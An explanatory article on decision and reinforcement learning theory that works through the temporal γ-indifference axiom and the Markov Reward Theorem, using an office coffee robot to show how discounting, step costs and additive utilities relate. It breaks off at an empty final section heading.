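# Temporal indifference at a discount factor of one: should an agent care which of two histories is delayed?

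## What does it mean to have preferences over histories?

Temporal γ-indifference is a condition on how an agent ranks histories, or possible courses of experience. It comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how systems learn from a numerical signal called reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) introduced it as the last of five axioms that together determine which goals an agent can pursue by adding up rewards. The first four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory, and the fifth governs what happens to a preference when an extra step comes before the things the agent is comparing. When the discount factor is one and two histories are equally likely, the agent does not care which of them the extra step delays, even if it much prefers one of them. Whether a rational agent has to share that indifference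 depends partly on what its preferences are about, which in this theory is histories.

### Histories and lotteries

A transition is one step of experience. Bowling and colleagues usually treat it as an observation followed by an action, but their axioms work with any countable set of transitions. An office robot with just three transitions is enough to show how the axioms work: in w it waits, in f it fetches a coffee, and in s it spills one.

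A history is a finite sequence of transitions, written in the order in which they happen. So wf is the history in which the robot waits and then fetches a coffee, and fw is the one in which it fetches first and waits afterward. They contain the same steps but they are two different histories, and an agent may rank them differently. The empty history, written ε, has no steps at all. (The formula that Bowling and colleagues give for the set of all histories starts at length one, which would leave ε out. Their main theorem gives ε a utility, so it has to be in the set.)

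The robot will not always know which history it is going to get. A lottery is a probability distribution over histories that gives positive probability to only finitely many of them. If the robot sets out for coffee and drops the cup one time in ten, it faces the lottery

A = 0.9 f + 0.1 s.

The plus sign separates alternatives, so the robot either fetches the coffee or spills it, rather than doing part of each. A single history also counts as a lottery, in which that history has probability one.

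Two operations build new lotteries out of old ones. Mixing changes the odds: pA + (1 − p)B is the lottery that runs A with probability p and B otherwise. Mixing A half and half with a certain wait gives 0.45 f + 0.05 s + 0.5 w. Prepending adds a step to the front: t·h is the history h with the transition t before it, and t·A puts t in front of every history in A. Making the robot wait before its coffee run gives

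w·A = 0.9 wf + 0.1 ws.

Prepending a step t to a lottery makes every possible history one step longer and leaves the probabilities unchanged. So t·(pA + (1 − p)B) is the same lottery as p(t·A) + (1 − p)(t·B). In this notation, it makes no difference whether the coin that chooses between A and B lands before or after step t.

An agent's preferences are a ranking of these lotteries. A ≿ B means that the agent likes A at least as well as B, and A ∼ B means that it is indifferent between them. Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as such a ranking. The ranking does not refer to the robot's surroundings. The environment limits which histories the robot can bring about, but the ranking includes all histories, even those out of reach in this office.

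The ranking also covers histories of different lengths, so the agent must rank f against wf. Bowling and colleagues compare policies (rules for choosing actions) only after they have run for the same number of steps and so produced histories of equal length. Choosing between policies at a fixed time therefore never requires comparing f with wf. The fifth axiom still relies on such comparisons, because it mixes a delayed lottery with an undelayed one.

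### The four axioms and the utility they produce

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed what conditions an agent's ranking of lotteries must meet for the agent to count as maximizing the expectation of some number. The axioms below are theirs, applied to histories.

- Completeness: for any lotteries A and B, either A ≿ B or B ≿ A, or both.
- Transitivity: if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C.
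- Independence: for any lottery C and any probability p strictly between 0 and 1, A ≿ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≿ pB + (1 − p)C.
- Continuity: if A ≿ B ≿ C, then for some probability p the agent is indifferent between B and pA + (1 − p)C.

By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, a ranking satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u with two properties: the agent weakly prefers A to B exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B), and the utility of a lottery is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its histories. Textbooks usually state the theorem for finitely many outcomes, but it also holds for the infinitely many histories here because each lottery involves only finitely many of them.

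The theorem fixes u up to a positive scale factor and an added constant. Suppose the robot prefers f to w and w to s, and is indifferent between w for certain and a lottery with a two-thirds chance of f and a one-third chance of s. If we set u(s) = 0 and u(f) = 1, then u(w) must be 2/3. We could also multiply these values by 3 and subtract 2, which gives u(s) = −2, u(w) = 0 and u(f) = 1. Both scales describe the same preferences. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, but the ratios of gaps between utilities are the same on every scale. Here, the gap between w and f is always half the gap between s and w. The fifth axiom is a condition on the ratio of two such gaps.

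Each of the four axioms can be disputed. Completeness rules out an agent that has no view about how two things compare, which is different from being indifferent between them. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan argue in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that this excludes some goals a person might sincerely hold. They draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang's work on values that may not be comparable, such as happiness and justice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), many philosophers deny that rationality requires completeness.

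The economist Maurice Allais devised a famous counterexample to independence, which the encyclopedia presents as a draw from a hundred tickets. Many people would rather have $2,400 for certain than a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. Suppose those 66 tickets now pay nothing in either option. The first option then pays $2,400 on 34 tickets and the second pays $2,500 on 33, and many of the same people switch to the second. Both options changed in the same way, so the switch violates independence, yet the people who make it do not seem obviously irrational.

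These objections apply to expected utility theory as a whole and don't depend on the fifth axiom. Bowling and colleagues accept the theory's four axioms and ask what has to be added to them.

### A reward that needs the whole past

The theorem treats each history as a single outcome and does not constrain how the utilities of different histories relate to each other. Any assignment of numbers to histories is allowed, as long as the utility of a lottery is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its possible histories.

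Suppose the robot works for someone who wants one coffee, is indifferent to a second, and minds a spill whenever it happens. Keep u(w) = 0, u(f) = 1 and u(s) = −2, and set u(ε) = 0, which fixes the additive constant. Let u(ff) = 1, since the second coffee adds nothing, and u(fs) = −1, since a spill after a coffee still subtracts 2. This ordinary goal satisfies all four axioms.

It is easy to turn any such utility into a stream of rewards. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for a transition t that follows a history h as the change in utility it causes:

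r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h).

Here t goes on the end of the history, whereas prepending puts it at the front. For a history of three steps the rewards add up to

r(t₁; ε) + r(t₂; t₁) + r(t₃; t₁t₂) = u(t₁t₂t₃) − u(ε),

because each intermediate utility appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. With u(ε) = 0, the total reward is exactly the utility of the history. Maximizing expected total reward and satisfying the preferences are then the same thing, for every goal that obeys the four axioms.

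In general, the reward r depends on the entire past. In the example, the first coffee earns r(f; ε) = 1 and the second earns r(f; f) = 0, even though the transition is the same both times. The robot must therefore remember whether it has already brought a coffee to know what the next one is worth. One bit of memory is enough here, but Bowling and colleagues point out that an agent with limited memory, or an outside observer with the same limits, may be unable to compute a reward that depends on the entire past.

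### Markov reward and the discount factor

A Markov reward r(t) avoids the problem by depending only on the current transition t, so it is the same every time t occurs. For the robot, we might take r(w) = 0, r(f) = 1 and r(s) = −2.

To get from separate rewards to the value of a history we also need a rule for combining them, and the usual rule involves a discount factor, a number γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks whatever comes later. With a constant discount factor, a history of three steps is worth

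r(t₁) + γ r(t₂) + γ² r(t₃).

If γ = 1, this is the plain sum of the rewards. If γ is below 1, each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ.

The discount need not be the same after every step. White (2016), in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, let it depend on the transition the agent has just made. Three steps are then worth

r(t₁) + γ(t₁) r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂) r(t₃).

The third reward is multiplied by the discounts of the two steps before it, and the third step's own discount would matter only if a fourth step followed. Grouping the terms as r(t₁) + γ(t₁)[r(t₂) + γ(t₂) r(t₃)] shows that γ(t) multiplies the value of everything after t. A constant discount factor is the case in which γ(t) is the same for every t.

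The value of a history can depend heavily on the discount factor. In the history fsf, the robot fetches a coffee, spills one and fetches another. With γ = 1, this history is worth 1 − 2 + 1 = 0. With γ = 0.9 throughout, it is worth 1 − 1.8 + 0.81 = 0.01. If γ is 0.9 after waiting and fetching but γ(s) = 0, the last coffee doesn't count because it comes after a spill, and the history is worth 1 − 1.8 = −0.8.

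White's practical aim was to use one formalism for both reinforcement learning tasks that end, such as a game, and tasks that go on indefinitely. Researchers had tended to treat the two separately. A discount of zero on the final transition marks the end of an episode without changing the environment. Discounts between 0 and 1 can be useful too. White tested a simulated taxi that had to collect a passenger and drop them off, with a penalty for every turn. When the discount at pickup was zero, the taxi minimized turns on the way to the passenger and ignored the turns it would need afterward, for a total reward of −8. With a discount of 0.1 at pickup and 0.99 elsewhere, it reached the passenger facing a better direction and scored −7.7.

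There is also a theoretical case for letting the discount vary. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) builds on an earlier result that derives a reward and a discount that depends on state and action from the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a consistency condition on plans. The derivation allows discounts above 1, so some actions may increase the weight of what follows them. Bowling and colleagues, by contrast, restrict γ(t) to between 0 and 1.

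### The reward hypothesis and the need for a fifth axiom

In 2004, the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximizing the expected total of a single number the agent receives, called the reward. If the hypothesis is right, a designer can in principle express any goal for a machine as a reward. Abel and colleagues list the hypothesis among the assumptions that the field tends to take for granted.

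The reward hypothesis is hard to prove or refute as an informal statement, because so much depends on what counts as a goal and what counts as receiving a number. One way to test it is to fix a type of goal and check whether Markov rewards can express every instance. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes a 2021 result of this type, in which the goal is a division of policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. For some divisions, no Markov reward r gives every acceptable policy a higher value than every unacceptable one.

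Bowling and colleagues wanted to find exactly when the reward hypothesis holds. They read "goals and purposes" as a ranking of lotteries over histories, and "cumulative sum" as a sum with transition-dependent discounts. The hypothesis then holds for a goal if some reward r and discount γ rank policies the same way the goal does. (Policies that run forever need a further convention.) On this reading, the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are enough if the reward may depend on the whole past, because r(t; h) reproduces the goal's ranking. But that makes the hypothesis true almost by definition, and the agent can no longer determine the reward from its latest experience alone.

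The example of the employer who wants one coffee proves that the four axioms are too weak to guarantee a Markov reward. Such a reward would need r(f) = u(f) = 1. The history ff would then be worth 1 + γ(f), and since u(ff) = 1, the discount γ(f) would have to be zero. But with γ(f) = 0 nothing after a coffee counts, so fs would be worth 1, when the employer puts it at −1. No choice of r and γ fits these preferences, although they satisfy all four axioms. Bowling and colleagues found a further condition, temporal γ-indifference, that separates the goals a Markov reward can express from those it cannot. It ties the preference gap between t·A and t·B to the gap between A and B.

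The result applies to two kinds of goal. A subjective goal belongs to the agent, and its histories consist of what the agent observes and does. An objective goal belongs to a designer, who may see more than the agent does, and its histories consist of the designer's observations. For example, if the robot has no sensor for spills but its employer can see the carpet, the employer can still rank histories that include spills and reward the robot accordingly. The five axioms then constrain the employer's preferences, and the robot only receives the reward, which the employer has already discounted.

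## What does the axiom say when the discount factor is one?

Temporal γ-indifference compares the strengths of two preferences, but if an agent prefers A to B and C to D, its ranking of those four lotteries doesn't show which preference is stronger. Bowling and colleagues therefore use mixtures of lotteries, because an agent's choices between mixtures depend on how strongly it prefers each part.

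### Comparing two preferences without utilities

Suppose an agent prefers A to B by exactly as much as it prefers C to D. In terms of utility,

u(A) − u(B) = u(C) − u(D).

Moving the negative terms across gives u(A) + u(D) = u(B) + u(C). If we halve both sides, each becomes the utility of an even mixture, so

½A + ½D ∼ ½B + ½C.

This last line states an indifference between two lotteries, without referring to utilities. We can read it as a choice between two upgrades. The agent starts with an even chance of B or D, and it can replace either B with A or D with C. If it doesn't care which, the two improvements are the same size.

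The idea goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who was working on the foundations of probability in the 1920s. Ramsey did not take probabilities as given, so he had to find an even chance before he could use one. MacBride, Marion and colleagues (2023) describe his method in *Notes to Frank Ramsey*. He took a proposition that the subject does not care about for its own sake, and two prizes that the subject values differently. If the subject doesn't mind which prize comes with the proposition being true and which with its being false, the subject must think it as likely true as false. Bowling and colleagues can skip this step because their lotteries come with probabilities.

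The same method works for unequal gaps. Suppose the agent prefers A to B by α times as much as it prefers C to D, where α is positive:

u(A) − u(B) = α[u(C) − u(D)].

Rearranging gives u(A) + αu(D) = u(B) + αu(C). The coefficients on each side now add up to 1 + α, so we divide by that to get probabilities:

1/(1 + α) A + α/(1 + α) D ∼ 1/(1 + α) B + α/(1 + α) C.

With α = 2, for example, the agent is indifferent between a one-third chance of the larger improvement and a two-thirds chance of the smaller one.

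### The axiom and its γ = 1 case

To get the axiom, we compare the gap between t·A and t·B with the gap between A and B, and use γ(t) as the factor. Temporal γ-indifference requires that, for every transition t and all lotteries A and B,

p(t·A) + (1 − p)B ∼ p(t·B) + (1 − p)A, where p = 1/(1 + γ(t)) and so 1 − p = γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)).

In utilities, this is u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)]. The number γ(t) may depend on t but not on A or B. If γ(t) = 0, the condition reduces to t·A ∼ t·B, so nothing that happens after t matters to the agent.

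If γ(t) = 1, all the weights are one half:

½(t·A) + ½B ∼ ½(t·B) + ½A.

Bowling and colleagues use this case as their first example, and their conference slides give the axiom only in this form. The indifference has to hold, in their words, "even if one history is highly preferred to the other". For the office robot, suppose a fair coin decides between a coffee and a spill, and a wait has to go before one of them. The axiom then requires

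½ wf + ½ s ∼ ½ ws + ½ f.

An employer with these preferences much prefers the coffee to the spill, but doesn't care which of them the wait delays.

The reason Bowling and colleagues give is that the agent must experience t whichever history comes after it. Strictly, the agent experiences the extra t with probability one half, since t precedes only one of two equally likely histories. But that probability is the same in both mixtures, and so is the expected number of steps, so their reason still holds.

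It explains only part of the indifference, though. The agent has the same chance of experiencing t in both mixtures, so even if t is unpleasant, its value doesn't affect the choice. The history that follows t could still lose value by coming later. An agent with γ(t) = 0.9 also has that same chance of experiencing t, but it cares which history t precedes.

The γ = 1 condition is easier to interpret if we rearrange it as

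u(t·A) − u(A) = u(t·B) − u(B).

Putting t in front changes the utility of every lottery by the same amount. The general representation theorem for γ(t) between 0 and 1 builds on the same idea. The condition covers every transition, not only waits, so an extra coffee at the start must add as much utility to a history full of coffees as to one with none.

### Ten coffees or two

Suppose the robot now works for an office where every coffee counts equally, so that r(f) = 1 and γ(f) = 1. Waiting is a pure delay, with r(w) = 0. Let g be the history in which the robot fetches ten coffees, worth 10, and m the history in which it fetches two, worth 2. A fair coin flip determines whether g or m happens, and the office manager chooses which of them will start with a wait.

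If γ(w) = 1, a wait does not change the value of each history. Putting the wait before g gives ½ × 10 + ½ × 2 = 6, and putting it before m gives ½ × 2 + ½ × 10 = 6, so the manager is indifferent between the two.

If γ(w) = 0.9, then w·g is worth 9 and w·m is worth 1.8. The two even mixtures now have different values:

- wait before g: ½ × 9 + ½ × 2 = 5.5
- wait before m: ½ × 1.8 + ½ × 10 = 5.9

The manager wants the wait to go before the worse history, because the wait takes away a tenth of whatever follows it, and a tenth of 2 is less than a tenth of 10. For any lotteries A and B, the advantage of delaying B rather than A in an even mixture is

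½(1 − γ(t))[u(A) − u(B)].

Here that comes to ½ × 0.1 × 8 = 0.4. The advantage is zero when γ = 1, however large the gap between A and B, but grows in proportion to the gap for any smaller γ. An agent that discounts even slightly will therefore care a great deal about which history is delayed if the gap is large enough.

The manager with γ(w) = 0.9 still satisfies the general axiom, which here gives the delayed history a weight of 1/1.9 (about 0.526) and the other history a weight of 0.9/1.9 (about 0.474). Putting the wait before g gives (9 + 0.9 × 2)/1.9, and putting it before m gives (1.8 + 0.9 × 10)/1.9. Both equal 10.8/1.9, or about 5.68.

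So at these weights the manager chooses between a 52.6% chance of ten coffees after a wait and a 47.4% chance of ten coffees right away, with two coffees as the alternative in each case. The better odds exactly make up for the delay. For γ below 1, then, the axiom requires the same increase in probability to make up for the delay in all pairs of lotteries, rather than indifference to the delay itself. The two mixtures offer the same odds of g only when γ = 1, and then they differ only in where the wait falls.

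### Reading the discount factor from choices

An observer who knows neither the agent's utilities nor its discount factor can find γ(t) by varying the weights. Choose A and B so that the agent prefers A, and look for the weight p at which

p(t·A) + (1 − p)B ∼ p(t·B) + (1 − p)A.

In utilities, p[u(t·A) − u(t·B)] = (1 − p)[u(A) − u(B)], and so

γ(t) = (1 − p)/p.

A break-even weight of ½ means that γ(t) = 1, a weight of 0.6 means that γ(t) = 2/3, and a weight of 1 means that γ(t) = 0. A weight below ½ would mean that γ(t) is greater than 1, which Bowling and colleagues exclude. To find the break-even weight, the observer could start with p = ½ and, if the agent wants t to go before the worse lottery, raise p until the agent's preference switches.

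Economists have used a similar method on people. Laury, McInnes and colleagues (2012), in *Avoiding the Curves*, offered participants a 50% chance of $200 in three weeks or a chance of the same $200 in twelve weeks. Over twenty choices, the chance of the later payment rose from 50% to 64.7%. Someone who is indifferent when the later chance is 52.7% values the later prize at 0.5/0.527, or about 95%, of the earlier one. If B is worth nothing and the delay is pure, the test for γ(t) has the same form, since it compares a chance p of getting A late with a chance 1 − p of getting it now.

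The prize is the same size at both dates, so the experimenters did not need to know how much more someone values $400 than $200. With this method, the average discount rate was 12.2% a year. When Laury and colleagues instead estimated it from choices between different amounts of money, and assumed that twice the money is worth twice as much, they got 55.5%. Much of the apparent impatience in that higher estimate was probably due to the diminishing value of money.

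The test for γ(t) needs an A and a B that the agent values differently. If u(A) = u(B), the axiom makes t·A and t·B equally good too, so the agent is indifferent at every p. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, find the same limitation in a closely related theory, where the histories that can follow a transition depend on the state it leads to. In that theory, the factor that a transition applies to the future is unique unless every history that could follow is exactly as good as the empty history, in which case any factor fits the preferences equally well.

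Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that recovers γ(t) by a different route. It performs the transition twice and computes

γ(t) = u(t·t)/u(t) − 1.

If a step t has utility −1 and two such steps have utility −1.9, the discount factor is u(t·t)/u(t) − 1 = (−1.9)/(−1) − 1 = 0.9. The formula doesn't work for a pure delay, because u(t·t) and u(t) are both zero. This is a limitation of the algorithm rather than the axiom, and the break-even weight still gives the discount factor as long as the agent cares about something that can come after the delay.

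Choices can also refute the axiom, because it requires the same break-even weight for every pair A and B. The employer who wants only one coffee violates this requirement. If t is fetching a coffee, the break-even weight is 1 for A = f and B = ε, but ½ for A = ε and B = s.

### A cost of waiting is different from a discount

An agent can satisfy the γ = 1 axiom and still prefer A to t·A. Suppose the office manager gives every wait a reward of r(w) = −1 and does not discount what comes after it. Then w·g is worth 9 and w·m is worth 1. Putting the wait before g gives ½ × 9 + ½ × 2 = 5.5, and putting it before m gives ½ × 1 + ½ × 10 = 5.5. This manager satisfies the axiom for waiting but would still rather have ten coffees now than after a wait.

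The table compares four managers who differ only in how they treat a wait. Its last two columns show the values of the even mixtures.

| Manager | w·g | w·m | Wait before g | Wait before m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cost, γ(w) = 1 | 10 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| No cost, γ(w) = 0.9 | 9 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| Cost of 1, γ(w) = 1 | 9 | 1 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Cost of 1, γ(w) = 0.9 | 8 | 0.8 | 5 | 5.4 |

A waiting penalty of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9 both reduce the value of the ten coffees from 10 to 9. For the two coffees, the penalty still subtracts 1, but the discount subtracts only 0.2. They have opposite effects on a spill, which is worth −2. A manager with γ(w) = 0.9 and no waiting penalty values ws at −1.8 and would rather delay the spill, while a manager with a waiting penalty of 1 and no discount values ws at −3 and would rather have the spill right away.

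An observer can therefore test the reward r(t) and the discount factor γ(t) separately. If the agent prefers the empty history to a wait t with nothing after it, r(t) is negative. The break-even weight measures γ(t), and r(t) does not affect that weight because t appears with probability p on both sides and its reward cancels.

Designers of learning systems often use a penalty per step to make an agent hurry. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) describes work from 1993 by Koenig and Simmons, who compared two ways to reward an agent for reaching a goal. One gives a reward of 1 on arrival and 0 before then, and the other gives a penalty for every step until arrival. With γ = 1, an agent with the arrival reward is indifferent between taking three steps and three hundred, while an agent with the step penalty prefers the shortest route. Both satisfy the γ = 1 axiom. Koenig and Simmons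 argued that the penalty can also make learning much faster. If a learner's initial estimates are all zero, the time it takes to learn good behavior from the arrival reward alone can grow exponentially with the number of states.

Discounting step costs can weaken an agent's incentive to finish. Suppose idling costs 1 per step, and the agent can end those costs for good by going to its goal, at an immediate cost of 12. With γ = 0.9, the total cost of idling stays below 10 however long the agent idles, so it never goes to the goal. With γ = 1, the agent should go to the goal if it expects to run for more than 12 steps, because idling for that long would cost more than 12. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) warns more generally that an agent that minimizes discounted costs may never go to a goal it could have reached.

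Choices between certain outcomes are not enough to distinguish a cost of delay from a discount. *The Bargaining Trap* (Schweighofer-Kodritsch, 2021) studies a buyer and a seller who haggle over a price and each lose a fixed amount for every round without a deal. Taking exponentials turns this fixed cost into a constant discount factor without changing the ranking of any certain deals. Because of the original cost, the bargainers in the discounted version still prefer getting nothing sooner to getting nothing later. Under pure time preferences, as Schweighofer-Kodritsch defines them, they would not care when they got nothing.

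A small example shows how lotteries break the tie. Suppose one manager values three coffees at 3 and one coffee at 1, and subtracts 1 for a wait. A second manager values them at 8 and 2, and halves the value for a wait. After a wait, three coffees and one coffee are worth 2 and 0 to the first manager, and 4 and 1 to the second. Both managers rank the four possibilities in the same order: three coffees now, three after a wait, one now, one after a wait.

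If a fair coin decides between three coffees and one, the mixture is worth 1.5 to the manager with the fixed cost, whichever history the wait precedes. To the manager who halves, it is worth 3 if the wait precedes the three coffees and 4.5 if it precedes the one. The γ = 1 condition on waiting therefore holds for the manager with the fixed cost and fails for the other, even though they agree about every certain outcome. Schweighofer-Kodritsch notes that the equivalence between costs and discounts depends on the absence of randomization. This is also why the axiom restricts an agent's attitude to risk, although it is about delay.

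## Which utility functions satisfy the axiom?

The four office managers in the table above treat a wait differently, but they all value a history by taking the reward for the first step and adding the value of the remaining steps multiplied by some factor. An agent satisfies the five axioms if and only if it values histories this way, with factors between 0 and 1. Bowling and colleagues call this result the Markov Reward Theorem. If the factor is 1 for every step, the value of a history is the sum of its rewards.

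### The Markov Reward Theorem

Bowling and colleagues prove that a ranking of lotteries satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and temporal γ-indifference if and only if there are a utility function u, a reward r(t) for each transition and a discount factor γ(t) between 0 and 1 for each transition such that:

1. u(ε) = 0.
2. u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h) for every transition t and history h.
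3. A ≿ B exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B).
4. The utility of a lottery is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its histories.

To get from the axioms to these conditions, start with the utility function that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem provides, and shift it so that u(ε) = 0. Define r(t) as u(t), the utility of the history that consists of t alone. Now apply temporal γ-indifference with a single history h as A and the empty history as B. Since t·ε is just t, the axiom becomes

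1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·h) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) ε ∼ 1/(1 + γ(t)) t + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) h.

The two sides must have equal utility. Multiplying both utilities by 1 + γ(t) gives

u(t·h) + γ(t)u(ε) = u(t) + γ(t)u(h).

The term with u(ε) is zero and u(t) is r(t), so u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h). If h has several steps, we can expand u(h) with the same equation, one step at a time. For three steps the result is r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃), which is White's discounted sum.

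For the converse, suppose that u, r and γ meet the four conditions. Conditions 3 and 4 give the four standard axioms, so only temporal γ-indifference remains. Condition 2 is about single histories, and we first have to extend it to lotteries. If A gives history h the probability A(h), then t·A gives t·h that same probability. The utility of t·A is therefore the sum of A(h)[r(t) + γ(t)u(h)] over all h. The probabilities add up to 1, so

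u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A).

The same holds for B. Subtracting the equation for B from the equation for A cancels r(t) and leaves u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)], which is temporal γ-indifference in terms of utilities.

The first half of the proof used the axiom only for pairs in which B is the empty history, and the second half derives it for all pairs. An observer who already knows that an agent satisfies the four standard axioms can therefore test the fifth by comparing each history with the empty one. The proof also does not require γ(t) to be at most 1. Bowling and colleagues chose that limit to define what counts as a discount, and the same argument works for any factor of zero or more.

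A revised version of the paper states the theorem more carefully and links to a formalization in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs. In the 2023 conference version, Bowling and colleagues wrote conditions 1 and 2 as definitions of u and numbered only the other two. But the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem has already supplied u, so condition 2 has to be proved. The 2023 proof of the converse also covered only single histories, although the axiom is about lotteries, so the revision adds the averaging step above as a lemma. These changes repair the presentation and leave the result the same.

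### Without discounting, only the counts matter

With γ(t) = 1 for every transition, the theorem gives

u(t₁t₂…tₙ) = r(t₁) + r(t₂) + … + r(tₙ).

The γ = 1 axiom therefore leaves very little freedom in how an agent assigns utilities to histories. The office robot has three transitions, which make 88,572 histories of one to ten steps. Each history could have a utility unrelated to the others under the four standard axioms alone, but with the γ = 1 axiom, r(w), r(f) and r(s) determine all of the utilities.

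The order of the steps also stops mattering, because the utility of a history depends only on how many times each transition occurs. For example, wf and fw are both worth r(w) + r(f), so the agent must be indifferent between them. Indifference to order isn't enough to satisfy the axiom, though. The employer who wants just one coffee is also indifferent to order, but values the first coffee at 1 and the second at 0, while the γ = 1 axiom requires every coffee to count the same.

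The theorem also simplifies the history-dependent reward, r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h). With γ = 1, this reward equals r(t) for every h. With discounting, it equals r(t) multiplied by the product of the discount factors of all the steps in h, so the agent only needs to remember that product about its past.

### Additivity and the swap condition

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh had already characterized plain sums of rewards, using an axiom they call additivity. In the notation used here, it requires that for any histories h₁ and h₂, any lotteries A, B, C and D and any probability p,

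p(h₁·A) + (1 − p)C ≿ p(h₁·B) + (1 − p)D

exactly when

p(h₂·A) + (1 − p)C ≿ p(h₂·B) + (1 − p)D.

Here A and B follow the same past, and replacing that past with another must not change the comparison, even if C and D differ. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh concede that the axiom is hard to interpret.

The γ = 1 axiom follows from it at once. Let h₁ be a single step t, let h₂ be empty, and set p = ½, C = B and D = A. The second comparison is now between ½A + ½B and ½B + ½A. These are the same lottery, so the comparison holds, and by additivity the first one must hold too:

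½(t·A) + ½B ≿ ½(t·B) + ½A.

Exchanging A and B in this argument gives the opposite preference, so the agent is indifferent.

The reverse is also true for an agent that satisfies the four standard axioms. If utilities are sums, u(h₁·A) = u(h₁) + u(A), so the value of the shared past appears on both sides with weight p and cancels. Additivity and the γ = 1 axiom are then equivalent, as Bowling and colleagues state. However, their printed proof that additivity implies the γ = 1 axiom has a gap. They set C = D, which reduces additivity to memorylessness, and then cite their theorem on memorylessness, which guarantees a discount factor but not that it equals 1. The derivation above fills the gap, and Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh take nearly the same step, with B = ε, in their proof.

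Additivity implies a rule that is easier to check against a real task. If one history has a better first part than another and a second part that is at least as good, it is better overall. Discounts that vary from step to step can break this rule. Suppose step x rushes a coffee and damages the machine, with r(x) = 1 and γ(x) = 0.1, while step w is a wait, with r(w) = 0 and γ(w) = 1. On its own, x is better than w. But if the ten coffees in g come next, x·g is worth 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2 and w·g is worth 10.

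In an appendix, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh offer an alternative that is easier to read. They credit it to a 1976 work by Meyer, who was extending utility theory to time series of real numbers. For any four histories,

½(h₁·h₃) + ½(h₂·h₄) ∼ ½(h₁·h₄) + ½(h₂·h₃).

A fair coin decides between two beginnings, each with its own ending, and the agent doesn't mind if the endings trade places. Because it compares lotteries, this swap condition also restricts the agent's attitude to risk. If h₁ is a single step t and h₂ is empty, the condition becomes

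½(t·h₃) + ½h₄ ∼ ½(t·h₄) + ½h₃,

which is the γ = 1 axiom for single histories, and averaging extends it to lotteries. So the γ = 1 axiom looks like a small part of the swap condition. It nevertheless implies the whole condition, because when utilities are sums, both sides are worth half of u(h₁) + u(h₂) + u(h₃) + u(h₄).

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh propose adding the swap condition to memorylessness. If an agent satisfies the four standard axioms, however, the swap condition is enough to make its utility a sum, and any agent whose utility is a sum is memoryless. Memorylessness therefore doesn't need to be assumed separately.

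### Memorylessness leaves the factor open

Memorylessness is the weaker condition that A ≿ B exactly when t·A ≿ t·B. It resembles stationarity, which the economist Tjalling Koopmans proposed in 1960. An agent with this property can ignore what has already happened when it compares possible futures.

To find out which utility functions are memoryless, consider the utility of t·A as a function of A. Memorylessness means that this function ranks lotteries exactly as u does. It also averages over probabilities as u does. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, two such functions can differ only by a positive scale factor and an added constant, so

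u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A), with γ(t) > 0.

This is the recursion from the Markov Reward Theorem, except that γ(t) can be any positive number. If each coffee doubles the value a manager assigns to everything after it, then γ(f) = 2. This manager is memoryless but violates the official form of the axiom.

Bowling and colleagues prove the same result slightly differently, by writing each history as a mixture of the best and worst histories. This doesn't always work, because there may be no best history. For example, if every coffee adds 1 and nothing is discounted, adding a coffee to any history makes a better one. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh avoid this problem by using the uniqueness part of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which doesn't require a best or worst history.

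A more serious problem is that the equivalence between memorylessness and temporal γ-indifference fails when γ(t) = 0. Bowling and colleagues state that it holds for any γ(t) ≥ 0, but their proof assumes that γ(t) is positive. If γ(s) = 0, nothing after a spill matters to the agent, so it is indifferent between sf and s. A memoryless agent would then also be indifferent between f and the empty history, but this agent prefers f because it wants coffee.

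Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, fix this by allowing a prepended step either to preserve every comparison between lotteries or to make the agent indifferent between all of them. They call the second kind of step terminal, because nothing that happens afterward can affect the outcome. Memorylessness then allows any factor of zero or more, and (unless the agent is indifferent to everything) γ(t) = 0 exactly when t is terminal.

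The table shows which conditions hold for five ways of valuing coffees, waits and spills. Factors that a row does not mention are 1.

| How the agent values histories | Memoryless | Memoryless, allowing terminal steps | Temporal γ-indifference | Additive (γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum of rewards | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| γ(w) = 0.9 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| γ(f) = 2 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
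| γ(s) = 0 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Only the first coffee counts | No | No | No | No |

### Computing the reward and the discount

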